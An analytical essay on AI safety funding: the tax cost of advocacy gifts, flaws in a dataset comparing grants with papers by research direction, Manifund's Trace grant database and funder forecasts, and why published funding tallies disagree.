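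The 2026 post works out what that costs. From 2026, US taxpayers can't deduct gifts up to 0.5% of their income, and the federal benefit on the rest is at most 35%. For a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3), the cost after tax is

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

The same donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at no greater personal cost. That gift does more good than $1,000,000 to the 501(c)(3) only if each dollar achieves more than about 1.52 times as much (1,000,000 / 658,750 ≈ 1.52). State taxes can raise this threshold, and the calculation is different for gifts of shares. For a gift too small to qualify for any deduction, the threshold is 1.

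Dickens doubted that legal status explained much of the funding shortage, because nearly all the 501(c)(3) advocacy groups he had named were short of money too. If he is right, many foundations could fund more advocacy without giving to a 501(c)(4).

### The risk of doing harm

Funders also have a reason to hold advocacy to a higher standard than research, because clumsy advocacy can turn a party against AI safety or help pass a bad law, while a useless paper mostly wastes money. The former CAIP employee agreed that the standard should be higher but thought funders had raised it too far. CAIP had tried to limit the danger by building relationships with both parties. The former employee also argued that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so advocacy should be judged against what the debate would be like without careful advocates.

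*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* goes further and replies that AI policy is already partisan and existing rules are flawed. That does not answer the objection, because a partisan issue can become more partisan. A better reply would show which kinds of advocacy make things worse.

Dickens offers some evidence on whether advocacy backfires. He reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones increased public support, although many people expect the opposite, while violent ones seemed to backfire. He infers that milder forms of advocacy are also unlikely to backfire, but admits he has no direct evidence for this. Winning over the public is also different from winning over a senator whose party leaders oppose regulation. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he writes that he doesn't understand why, so he may be missing something.

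He does think that AI risk advocacy has done harm before, because warnings that AI would be enormously important encouraged people to build it, either to get there ahead of someone less careful or to beat China. He therefore thinks advocates should stress that AI is dangerous whoever builds it. Richard Ngo has expressed a similar concern about campaigns that raise alarm without a concrete proposal. The head of CeSIA partly agrees, but thinks advocates now have enough specific requests to make, such as enforcement of the European code of practice for AI companies.

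People who favour advocacy disagree about how permanent a bad law would be. Dickens is not very worried, because legislators can pass another law later, and early environmental laws grew stronger over time. The former CAIP employee points out that Congress fully repeals fewer than one law per two-year session on average, and suggests writing an expiry date into AI legislation. Both can be right, since strengthening a weak law may be easier than removing a harmful one. If so, a donor has less reason to worry about a modest bill than about one that creates a powerful regulator with the wrong aims.

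Some funders also fear that a low-quality advocacy group will use up politicians' limited attention. The former employee replied that one group's work can create openings for others. Representative Bill Foster spoke at a CAIP event where researchers demonstrated AI risks, and he later attended other AI safety events. But if, as Green-Lowe estimated, the average staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI, a bad meeting could use most of that time. Funders have good reason to be selective about advocacy groups, even if the field has too few of them.

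## Comparing grants with published papers across 18 research directions

Green-Lowe counted people to judge how neglected advocacy was. The compiler of the genealogy of AI safety, posted on LessWrong in 2026, counted papers instead. The genealogy lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, covering 129 actors and 18 research directions, such as interpretability, evaluations and governance. After comparing grants with papers, the compiler claimed that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. The compiler also claimed that governance funding had risen 46-fold in five years and that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023. All three claims look weaker when checked against grant records.

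### Four kinds of money

The compiler kept four separate records of money:

| Record | Amount | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants | $763.6 million | 79 entries, each with a funder and a year |
| Donors' annual totals | $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy | A funder's whole AI safety budget for each year |
| Venture capital | $268.5 million | Investments in five start-ups |
| Pledges, budgets and estimates | no total | For example, the FTX Future Fund's launch pledge of $160 million |

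Adding these together would count some dollars several times. If Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a dollar in 2019, that dollar could appear among the itemised grants, in Open Philanthropy's total for the year, in MIRI's budget and in an estimate that the field spent $40 million in 2019. Venture capital overlaps less with the other records, but investors expect to get it back with a profit. A pledge may never become a grant. The compiler could trace only $18.7 million of the Future Fund's payments to named AI safety recipients.

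The compiler was right to separate the records, but the first one includes entries that combine many grants. McAleese's averages imply that SFF alone had made about 200 AI safety grants by the end of 2023, yet the genealogy has only 79 entries for all funders. The genealogy's $144 million for SFF matches the sum of SFF's yearly totals from 2020 to 2025. Only $83.6 million of the itemised money lacks a research direction, so at least $60 million of SFF's money must be assigned to particular directions, in amounts far larger than the individual grants.

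That makes the totals by direction unreliable. Field-building has the largest total at $326.1 million, followed by evaluations at $96.7 million, while interpretability has $1.04 million. The field-building figure includes a British government taskforce worth $125 million at the compiler's exchange rate. Subtracting it to estimate funding for fellowships and courses leaves about $201 million.

### The government share

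Of the itemised money, governments gave $339 million (44%), philanthropists gave $415 million (54%), and a fund set up by AI companies gave the rest. So even by the compiler's count, governments had not overtaken philanthropists over the whole period. The claim that they had can only be about yearly amounts since 2023.

Whether government funding exceeded philanthropic funding in 2023 depends mostly on how the British taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, is counted. The government announced £100 million for it that April, for work that included international coordination and regulation, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. If the whole sum is counted in 2023, government funding exceeds the roughly $80 million McAleese found for the main philanthropic funders that year. But the genealogy also gives the institute's budget as about £50 million a year,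 or roughly $63 million, which would not be enough.

Other government entries have the same problem. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, is listed with a $74 million programme. Canada's institute is listed with a five-year budget of $36.5 million and Australia's with a four-year budget of $19.7 million. Together with the taskforce, these announced budgets come to $255 million, three quarters of the government total. The compiler excluded the Future Fund's launch pledge from the grants because it was only an announcement, but did not apply that rule to governments.

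The government share under different treatments is:

| Treatment | Government | All money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the genealogy | $339m | $764m | 44% |
| Using annual totals for Open Philanthropy and the LTFF | $339m | $889m | 38% |
| Leaving out the four announced budgets | $84m | $508m | 16% |
| Making both changes | $84m | $633m | 13% |

The last two rows are too extreme, because these governments have certainly spent some of the money. But philanthropy is also undercounted. Coefficient Giving's figure of $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 alone is larger than the genealogy's $159 million total for the British institute. Governments have become major funders of the field, but the genealogy doesn't show that they give more than philanthropists.

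Government funders seem to matter most in evaluations, where four government bodies supply $76 million of the $96.7 million. But more than half of that total is the entire budgets of the Canadian and Australian institutes. The genealogy also includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which committed about $25 million to benchmarks in 2024. The compiler found no money for evaluations before 2024, but SFF gave $325,000 to the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center in 2023. If governments now pay for much of this testing, a donor has less reason to fund more of the same tests, although an institute's budget also covers its own staff and may leave little for outside groups.

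### Turning papers into a measure of attention

The compiler measured attention by searching arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, for phrases associated with each direction. The searches covered titles and abstracts from 2015 onwards, within subject categories chosen for each direction.

The paper counts depend heavily on the search phrases. Almost all the papers matched by "interpretability" alone were general machine learning, and removing the word cut that direction's count severalfold. A search for truthfulness mostly found papers on factual errors in language models, so the compiler left those results out of the field's total. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, from a project that tracks research trends, describes the underlying difficulty: AI safety has no single category in the main research archives and no widely accepted definition.

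Because one paper can also match several directions, the compiler ran a combined search that counts each paper once. It found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. These counts are the best guide to the field's growth, but they cannot show which directions are short of money.

For that, the compiler compared each direction with the average for the field. If direction k has P<sub>k</sub> papers and G<sub>k</sub> dollars of itemised grants, and r is the field's average number of papers per dollar, then

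gap of k = log<sub>2</sub> [P<sub>k</sub> / (r × G<sub>k</sub>)]

A gap of 0 means that a direction has as many papers as expected from its grants. A gap of 1 means twice as many, and −1 means half as many. Interpretability has 36.9 times as many as expected, a gap of about 5.2. The gap is negative for agent foundations, governance and scalable oversight, which is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

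The average is itself oddly low, at about $31,000 in grants per paper. The compiler counted 1,223 interpretability papers from 2020 to 2025. Dividing by 36.9 gives 33, the number of papers that $1.04 million would have produced at the average rate. Including papers from other years would make the amount per paper even lower. Few research groups could pay one person for a year with $31,000. Either the searches caught many irrelevant papers or someone else paid for most of the relevant ones, and probably both.

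The measure also cannot be calculated for a direction with no grants, because the formula would divide by zero. Any direction that philanthropists had ignored completely would therefore be missing from the chart. The compiler left out several such directions, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

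### The missing interpretability grants

A single grant shows that the genealogy's interpretability figure is too low. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose's interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. That grant, awarded in November 2023, is two and a half times the genealogy's total for the whole direction.

Several others are easy to find. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* records $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's group, which also exceeds the genealogy's total. Northeastern had received $116,072 a year earlier, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* describes a $737,000 grant in September 2024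 for research, course materials and mentoring. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1 million for a Harvard team working on interpretability, controllability and safety.

These five grants come to $5.59 million. Even if they already include everything that the compiler found, the multiple falls to

36.9 × 1.04 / 5.59 = 6.9

Interpretability would still have seven times as many papers as expected from its grants, down from 37 times. The ratio would fall further if the count included other grants, such as an earlier award to Northeastern in 2022 and whatever part of organisations' general support goes to interpretability.

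Including venture capital makes an even larger difference. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million, which the compiler reasonably left out of the grants but which is relevant to whether anyone funds interpretability. Adding it to the five grants, with the field average unchanged, lowers the multiple to 0.7, so interpretability would have fewer papers for its funding than the field average.

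The compiler acknowledged that the table has no separate column for recipients. Readers therefore cannot sort it by organisation and compare the result with a funder's own list, which makes omissions like these hard to notice.

### Governance before ChatGPT

The compiler wrote that governance "exploded after ChatGPT", which OpenAI released in November 2022. The evidence is a rise from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

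The series leaves out the field's largest governance grantee, the think tank CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years to start CSET, which works on security and new technology and initially focused on AI. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August. The three grants total $101.9 million, which fits CSET's report that its third round of funding took the total above $100 million.

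The table below adds them to the compiler's series in two ways, with all figures in millions of dollars. The first counts each grant in the year it was awarded. The second spreads the two long grants evenly over their terms and assumes that CSET spent the $8 million in 2021.

| Year | Compiler's series | With CSET, by award date | With CSET, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
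| 2019 | not given | at least 55 | at least 11 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 34.3 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 42.4 |

By award date, governance funding peaked in 2019, well before ChatGPT, and the 2023 total was a third as large. Spreading the grants over time shows steady growth, but most of that growth also came before ChatGPT. The increase from 2022 to 2023 was about 24%, compared with 79% in the compiler's series. The 46-fold rise is not very informative in any case, because it starts from only $0.4 million.

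The compiler knew about the 2019 grant and called it the largest governance grant of its period. That grant is probably among the itemised grants, which total about $128 million for 2014 to 2019, while the 46-fold rise comes from a different series. But the August 2021 grant must be missing from the itemised grants as well, because it is larger than the amount they leave room for. Subtracting the totals for the other periods leaves about $59 million for 2020 and 2021, and SFF accounts for $25 million of that, leaving $34 million.

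Open Philanthropy filed its $55 million grant to CSET under risks from advanced AI, though one could argue that CSET belongs outside AI safety because it also studies other technologies and national security. In 2019 the funder called the grant the best chance it expected for some time to address "one of the most important gaps we're aware of" in that cause, referring to policy advice. A series without CSET makes governance look badly neglected just when it received its largest grant.

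### Agent foundations and work that appears elsewhere

The compiler describes agent foundations as having faded. It has few recorded events after 2021, and the last is MIRI's move from research to communications and policy in 2024. Its wider family, which also includes forecasting and research on long-run strategy, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

But those percentages amount to about 6 of 9 events in the first period and 5 of 82 in the last. The first period lasted nine years and the last two and a half, so the number of such events per year rose. The compiler warned that event counts reflect how much they recorded rather than how much happened. The recent entries also came partly from a review of technical research and from government documents, which would add events in other directions.

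The negative gap for agent foundations has a similar weakness. It suggests that the direction has plenty of money for the number of papers it produces, but a search for the name misses papers written before the name existed. Researchers also publish much of their work outside the usual venues. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last conference of 2026, which had not yet taken place. It found 2,328 on AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, 27 on agent foundations and 26 on policy and governance. According to the accompanying text, conferences leave out much of the field's output, such as reports and blog posts. A think tank that briefs officials could therefore do excellent work and still have high funding per paper.

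Research on AI control has the same problem. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about it, while the genealogy lists $32 million in grants from 2021 to 2023 to Redwood Research, one of the field's main centres. Dividing the grants by the papers would give more than $3.5 million per conference paper, but that figure would not justify cutting funding for control.

### Neglect, or someone else's money

Even if the corrected figures still show many interpretability papers per grant dollar, universities and companies may already be paying for the work.

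Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, is an extreme example. The compiler found 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, but no itemised grants. The technique began as safety research and became a standard way to train commercial models. Companies therefore have a strong reason to fund it, and the lack of grants does not mean it is neglected.

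Companies have also produced some of the best-known interpretability research. Anthropic published studies of the inner workings of its Claude models, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for examining its Gemma models. These projects increase the number of papers but not the number of grants. The genealogy leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams.

The conference data suggest that support from outside the organisations and funders active in AI safety is common across the field. Of about 2,300 safety papers, only around 600 had a confirmed link to a list of these organisations and funders, which included the main AI companies. The share with a confirmed link fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The check probably missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain all the papers without a confirmed link. Open Philanthropy appeared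 in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the LTFF in 10.

The rest must have depended largely on university salaries, government research grants and other companies. *What holds AI safety together*, a co-authorship study of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, also found universities at the centre of the field. It found that company laboratories published a lot, but mostly without outside co-authors. As university researchers take up safety topics, the number of papers per philanthropic dollar rises even if no funder cuts a grant and every good proposal is funded.

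A supporter of more interpretability grants can reply that these papers may not address the dangers that safety funders care about. This objection is serious. The conference count doesn't score papers for relevance to human survival, because the language model judged it poorly and even people gave contradictory answers. Many of the 657 interpretability papers could be competent work on narrow problems, while harder questions, such as how to detect deception in a model, get little attention.

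The conference data allow a fairer comparison than the genealogy's because they are public and record each paper's topic and acknowledged funders. An analyst could count only the interpretability papers that philanthropists helped fund, then read the others to see which questions they leave unanswered. The Harvard grant, for instance, funds research on whether a language model forms an internal picture of its user. If few university or company researchers are working on that question, a donor has a reason to fund it even though interpretability already has many papers.

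## Manifund's 2026 grant database and list of funders

Trace, a public database that Manifund announced in August 2026, lets users sort grants by recipient, which is not possible with the genealogy's 79 grant entries. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Manifund built it after finding, during other projects, that simple questions were tedious to answer, such as how much money an organisation had raised and when.

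By 1 November, Manifund put the total at $3.5 billion, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. This added $700 million but only about 400 grants, so the average addition was roughly $1.75 million, nearly three times the earlier average. Very large grants made in 2026 probably explain some of the difference, but Trace also contains lump estimates of unreported giving, and Manifund may have added to those.

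### From a funder's website to a cause area

At the end of August, Trace drew on 23 sources. Most were funders' lists of grants, which Manifund collects automatically. Others were US tax filings, in which non-profits report the grants they make, and disclosures by recipients. Manifund already invites users to correct records, and it planned to add community suggestions.

Open Philanthropy listed a February 2025 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as $2,995,207 in general support, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The record shows who received the money and how much, but not how GovAI divided it between research and other work. Another grant to GovAI that month, of $441,613, is much easier to classify because its title includes "AI Governance Field-building".

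Trace lets users break down funding by cause area, using a tag on each grant. AI assigns most of these tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. When a grant's record includes only a title and a recipient, the AI has little information for classifying it, as Barnes did when he sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by hand. The AI has more information for EA Funds' grants because their records include a summary of each project, as *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains.

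Gaps in a funder's list can also carry over into Trace. EA Funds' public database lists 700 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, worth $30.6 million, but EA Funds' payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. Anyone who copies the database without correcting it will miss 123 grants and $4.9 million.

Using many sources creates a risk of counting a grant twice. The same payment can appear in both Jaan Tallinn's list of donations and SFF's list of recommendations, or on both FLI's website and its tax return. Manifund has published Trace's code and lets anyone download the data, so an analyst can check how Trace handles these cases.

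Trace also includes money from outside philanthropy. One of its sources is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose Alignment Project pools over £27 million from the institute's partners, including Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published how much each partner gave, so analysts can't separate the philanthropic money from the project's total.

Manifund's database, Trace, also includes many animal welfare grants because they came with the lists Manifund copied from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. Manifund has not tried to cover animal welfare fully, so Trace is a poor guide to how funding for that field compares with AI safety funding.

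### Estimates for unreported giving

Manifund defends its marked estimates of unreported giving by citing an essay called *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*.

AISTOF publishes no yearly totals, so Trace's figures for it depend largely on these guesses. In November, Trace estimated AISTOF's giving at $15 million for 2025, $25 million for 2026 and $47 million since it began. About $4.2 million of the $47 million, or 9%, was in itemised grants. That is close to the $4.5 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund's platform in 2025 and 2026, so Trace may have little detail on grants AISTOF made elsewhere.

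The estimate is also hard to reconcile with AISTOF's own statement that it has raised more than $30 million. A fund can't give away $47 million if it has raised only a little over $30 million. Either the statement is out of date or the estimate is too high.

Guessing AISTOF's giving is better than leaving it out, which would treat its giving as zero. But anyone who breaks down the funding by kind of work has to either drop the other 91% of AISTOF's money or also guess what it paid for.

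### The Donations List Website and other databases

Manifund calls Vipul Naik's Donations List Website a "spiritual predecessor" to Trace and uses some of its data. At Naik's request, Manifund warns users that he considers the data preliminary and has not fully vetted it. His site covers much more than AI safety. Longterm Wiki describes it as tracking $72.8 billion in donations from more than 75 donors between 1969 and 2023.

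*Announcing Trace* names four other databases: Longterm Wiki, OpenBook, the EA Grants Database and grantmaking.ai. Manifund thought none of them was comprehensive enough. Grantmaking.ai is housed under Manifund and has a different purpose. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, described it as a public database of projects that need money, with reviews to help donors judge them. AISafety.com keeps a list of funders, and according to *New AI safety funding newsletter* it also sends applicants news of openings and deadlines about twice a month.

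### The list of funders

Manifund first published its AI Safety Funder Bulletin in summer 2026, shortly before Trace. The bulletin was written for people seeking grants, looking to donate or hoping to work in grantmaking. It lists each funder's giving in 2025, expected giving in 2026, staff and ways to apply. Manifund has kept revising it, and several forecasts had changed a lot by 1 November.

The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those for 2025 come from the November edition. The summer edition listed $400 million for Coefficient Giving.

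| Funder | 2025 | 2026, summer forecast | 2026, November forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Other listed funders | 32 | about 40 | 93 |
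| Total | 566 | about 1,790 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% | 54% |

Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and funds work on AI safety and governance, mainly in Asia and Europe. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, chooses grants through a process modelled on SFF's.

Coefficient Giving's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because Manifund expects the other funders to give more than five times as much as in 2025. Part of that increase comes from better coverage. For example, Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

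Some money appears in two rows. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also funding $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round. Manifund thinks such overlaps make little difference to the overall picture. Adding Moskovitz's SFF money to Coefficient Giving's row would raise its 2026 share by less than two percentage points, assuming the $1 billion doesn't already include it.

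The forecasts for the other large funders matter more. Without the OpenAI Foundation, for example, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

### Where the forecasts come from

The summer forecast for Longview relied on a running total on its website. Manifund noted that Longview's giving to reduce AI risk stood at $89 million at the end of the year and $266 million in June, and doubled the difference:

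($266 million − $89 million) × 2 = $354 million

This assumes that all of the increase was new giving and that the second half of the year would match the first. The $89 million looks too low for the first assumption to hold. Subtracting the $60 million for 2025 leaves $29 million for 2018 to 2024, and Longview may have directed nearly that much in 2024 alone. So part of the increase may have come from Longview adding older grants to its total.

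In November, Manifund instead used $200 million. Longview had said in its hiring materials that it aimed to move that amount in 2026, but it has since taken the page down. If Longview did direct $177 million in the first half of the year, it would need only $23 million more to reach its target.

The forecast of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is even less certain. In summer, Manifund wrote that the foundation had already made $130 million in AI grants and planned to give $1 billion to all causes in 2026. Manifund gave no formula for its forecast, which is about twice the grants and a quarter of the planned total. The November edition describes the same announcement more cautiously, saying that in June the foundation was still working to finalise the $130 million and planned to invest the $1 billion over the following year, which runs into 2027.

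Grants also count toward the $1 billion when the foundation approves them, which may be long before it pays. Inside Philanthropy, a news site, reported in late September that the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grants across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million. It could therefore commit $250 million to AI work in 2026 but pay recipients much less than that by December.

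For Coefficient Giving, Manifund cites a May 2026 post that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the organization. He wrote that it expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, plus more from other donors it advised. But Coefficient Giving's hiring page for the same recruitment round, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gives about $1 billion as the total for AI and biosecurity together, which would leave less for AI.

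A later update supports Muehlhauser's version. In September, Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building, including $352 million in August. That total excludes more than $150 million for biosecurity. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) put its expected giving to all causes at $2 billion, so about half would go to AI.

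This increase was very uncertain at the start of the year. In March, Berger warned in his annual letter for Coefficient Giving that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because starting new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones.

The $1 billion is also a total of commitments. It probably includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch over three, so the recipients will spend much of the money after 2026.

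By mid-October, the two Coefficient Giving funds that Manifund uses had published only $287 million in grants for 2026, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August. That total excluded Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The figure for 2025 may be too low for the same reason. Manifund got $409 million by adding up the grants on those two funds' pages. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, and its AI governance team moved over $140 million that year. If none of the governance money is in the $351 million, the total is at least $491 million, a fifth more than Manifund's figure. But some overlap is likely, since the governance team also funds field-building and security work.

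Manifund used a mixture of methods to forecast grants by smaller funders. Its summer forecast for SFF was $30 million, the midpoint of SFF's announced range of $20 million to $40 million. SFF's evaluators then recommended $63 million in the main round alone. For BlueDot, Manifund initially based its forecast on a plan to give ten times the $400,000 that BlueDot had already granted. By November it could extrapolate from ten months of actual grants, and its forecast rose from $4 million to $11 million.

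The $100 million listed for Macroscopic is probably too high. Macroscopic wrote that it planned to give "up to" that amount across all its focus areas, including animal welfare and democracy, while the Bulletin is meant to count only AI safety. SFF's $64 million may also include some money for other causes.

Manifund also left some money out. NVIDIA has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. FLI gave $7.1 million in 2025, more than Manifund did, but has no row of its own. Manifund was wise to leave out the Navigation Fund, which once announced it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, because that money seems not to have materialised.

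### What a donor can learn from them

A donor considering an organisation can use Trace to see who has already supported it and whether it depends on one funder. An analyst can download every record and repeat a tally with a different definition of AI safety or a different set of tags, without first collecting the grant data. The Bulletin adds information about the coming year, such as which funders plan to expand and which accept applications. Manifund does not use Trace or the Bulletin to argue that any particular kind of work should get more money.

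Making that argument requires knowing why an organisation still lacks money. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, a reader who has sometimes evaluated applications for SFF named five groups, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He couldn't understand how they could be short of money when Coefficient Giving had more than its grantmakers could spend.

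Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving. Its next project might be worthwhile but fall below the funding bar. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at it.

These cases call for different responses from a donor, but they could all look the same in Trace. Muehlhauser added that an organisation might already have won a large grant that outsiders hadn't heard about. A database could reveal such grants, but only if funders published them promptly.

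Records of unsuccessful proposals would help more. grantmaking.ai's first round, which closed in July 2026, is a small example. It received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91, and gave a total of $1 million to 33 projects. If all 33 were among those endorsed, the other 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $1.8 million. This is evidence of unmet demand for small grants, though the endorsed projects might not have met a larger funder's standards.

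## Why the tallies disagree

Anyone who looks up how much Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety will find $177 million, $305 million and $336 million in just two analyses. Bad arithmetic explains little of this. The analysts chose different years, different kinds of work and different sets of grants. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and the genealogy of 323 events have four funders in common:

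| Funder | McAleese | Genealogy | Funder's own total, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336m | $176.8m from itemised grants, $304.5m from annual totals | not compared |
| SFF | $53m | $144.0m | $152m |
| FTX Future Fund | $20m to June 2022, $32m to August 2022 | $18.7m | not compared |
| LTFF | $10m | $6.4m from itemised grants, $3.6m from annual totals | $35.5m |

### Four funders, line by line

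The $176.8 million for Open Philanthropy is the sum of the grants that the genealogy's compiler entered individually. It is too low because the compiler missed several large ones. The $304.5 million is the sum of yearly totals, but for 2024 the compiler used $28 million, the figure Barnes found for technical grants alone by October, while McAleese found $63.6 million for AI safety as a whole that year.

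Without 2024, the compiler's yearly totals come to $276.5 million, about $60 million less than McAleese's figure for what seems to be the same period. The compiler used a technical total where one existed and a full total otherwise, so missing governance grants may explain the difference. CSET's $55 million grant of 2019 would account for nearly all of it, but the published series doesn't show whether the 2019 total includes that grant.

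The genealogy's figure for SFF is $91 million higher than McAleese's. About $59 million of that is from 2024 and 2025, which his running total seems to leave out. Most of the remaining $32 million probably went to other causes, since the compiler used SFF's totals for all causes and McAleese counted only AI safety. If so, AI received about 62% of SFF's money through 2023, compared with 86% in 2025.

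The compiler's yearly figures also differ from SFF's own. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* preserves a copy of SFF's home page from February 2026, which lists $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024. The compiler had $42.3 million and $24.0 million. Differences in how grants were dated probably explain some of the gap, because the two-year totals are closer, at $74 million for SFF and $66 million for the compiler.

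But dates can't explain why the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) total for 2024 is $21 million higher than the $19.86 million from its main grant round. SFF also has an Initiative Committee, which makes grants based on its own ideas and doesn't take applications. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* records one of these grants, for $1 million in 2024. That is about a twentieth of the difference, and SFF's other grants outside the round presumably account for the rest.

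The figures for the FTX Future Fund depend mainly on the cut-off date. McAleese's estimate rises from $20 million to $32 million when he extends the period from June to August 2022. The genealogy's $18.7 million is close to his June figure but covers named recipients through August. If it includes the $6.6 million that the compiler recorded for Redwood Research in July, only $12.1 million is left for the earlier months.

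At least one of the compiler's LTFF figures must be incomplete, because the fund's annual totals add up to $2.8 million less than the individual grants they should include.

### When a grant counts

Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $11,510,081 to that think tank in 2025, for two years of general support. A tally by award date counts the full amount in 2025, while one that spreads the grant evenly over its term counts about $5.8 million a year.

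The choice matters most when a funder is growing. Suppose a funder makes only two-year grants, and its awards rise from $100 million one year to $200 million the next. In the second year its grantees can spend

(100 + 200) / 2 = $150 million

so a tally by award date overstates that year's money by a third.

Some grants also depend on whether other donors give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, of which $9.71 million (28%) is matching pledges. Tallinn pays these only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. GovAI's $756,000, for example, includes a pledge of $696,000. SFF introduced the pledges that year, which makes 2025 harder to compare with 2024. The recommended total rose by 81%, but the unconditional part rose by only 30%.

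Late publication makes recent years look smaller, as it did for Coefficient Giving in 2026, when a $160 million grant to Resolution was missing. Smaller funders have also published late. In *July 2021*, which covers $982,469 of LTFF grants to 18 recipients, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described the report as "substantially delayed" and said that public reports on grantees were now optional. Open Philanthropy used its own criteria to decide which grants to list in its database, which also included impact investments.

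An analyst who can't wait for the records may use a funder's announced budget, but that figure can be too low or too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $10 million to $20 million in 2025 and recommended $34 million. For its main round in 2026, it expected $14 million to $28 million, and the total came to $63.64 million. The FTX Future Fund paid far less than the roughly $160 million it pledged at launch.

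### Who gets the credit

In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview and $90,000 for Manifund, together 6% of the round. All three recipients help move money to other organisations, so these grants are another possible source of double counting.

McAleese corrected for double counting in Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF, but he doesn't mention a similar correction for SFF. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. That money may therefore appear under both SFF and the LTFF in McAleese's chart, although it is too little to affect the field's total much.

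Even a single funder can credit the same money to different programmes in different totals. Lightspeed Grants recommended some grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or its sister company had already paid through Speculation Grants, which SFF uses to get money out before a main round ends. SFF credits this money to Lightspeed in its total of recommendations, but to the organisation that paid it in its total of distributions. An analyst who takes one programme's figure from the recommendations and another's from the distributions could count the same money twice or miss it.

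Tallies can also disagree about who received a grant, because projects that aren't charities often receive their grants through one. In SFF's 2025 round, Lightcone Infrastructure was due $1,311,000 for its own work. It was also the receiving charity for AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures and the research of John Wentworth and David Lorell, which together were due $1,197,000. US tax returns list the charity that received the money, so an analyst who relied on them would credit Lightcone with $2.5 million, almost twice its own grant.

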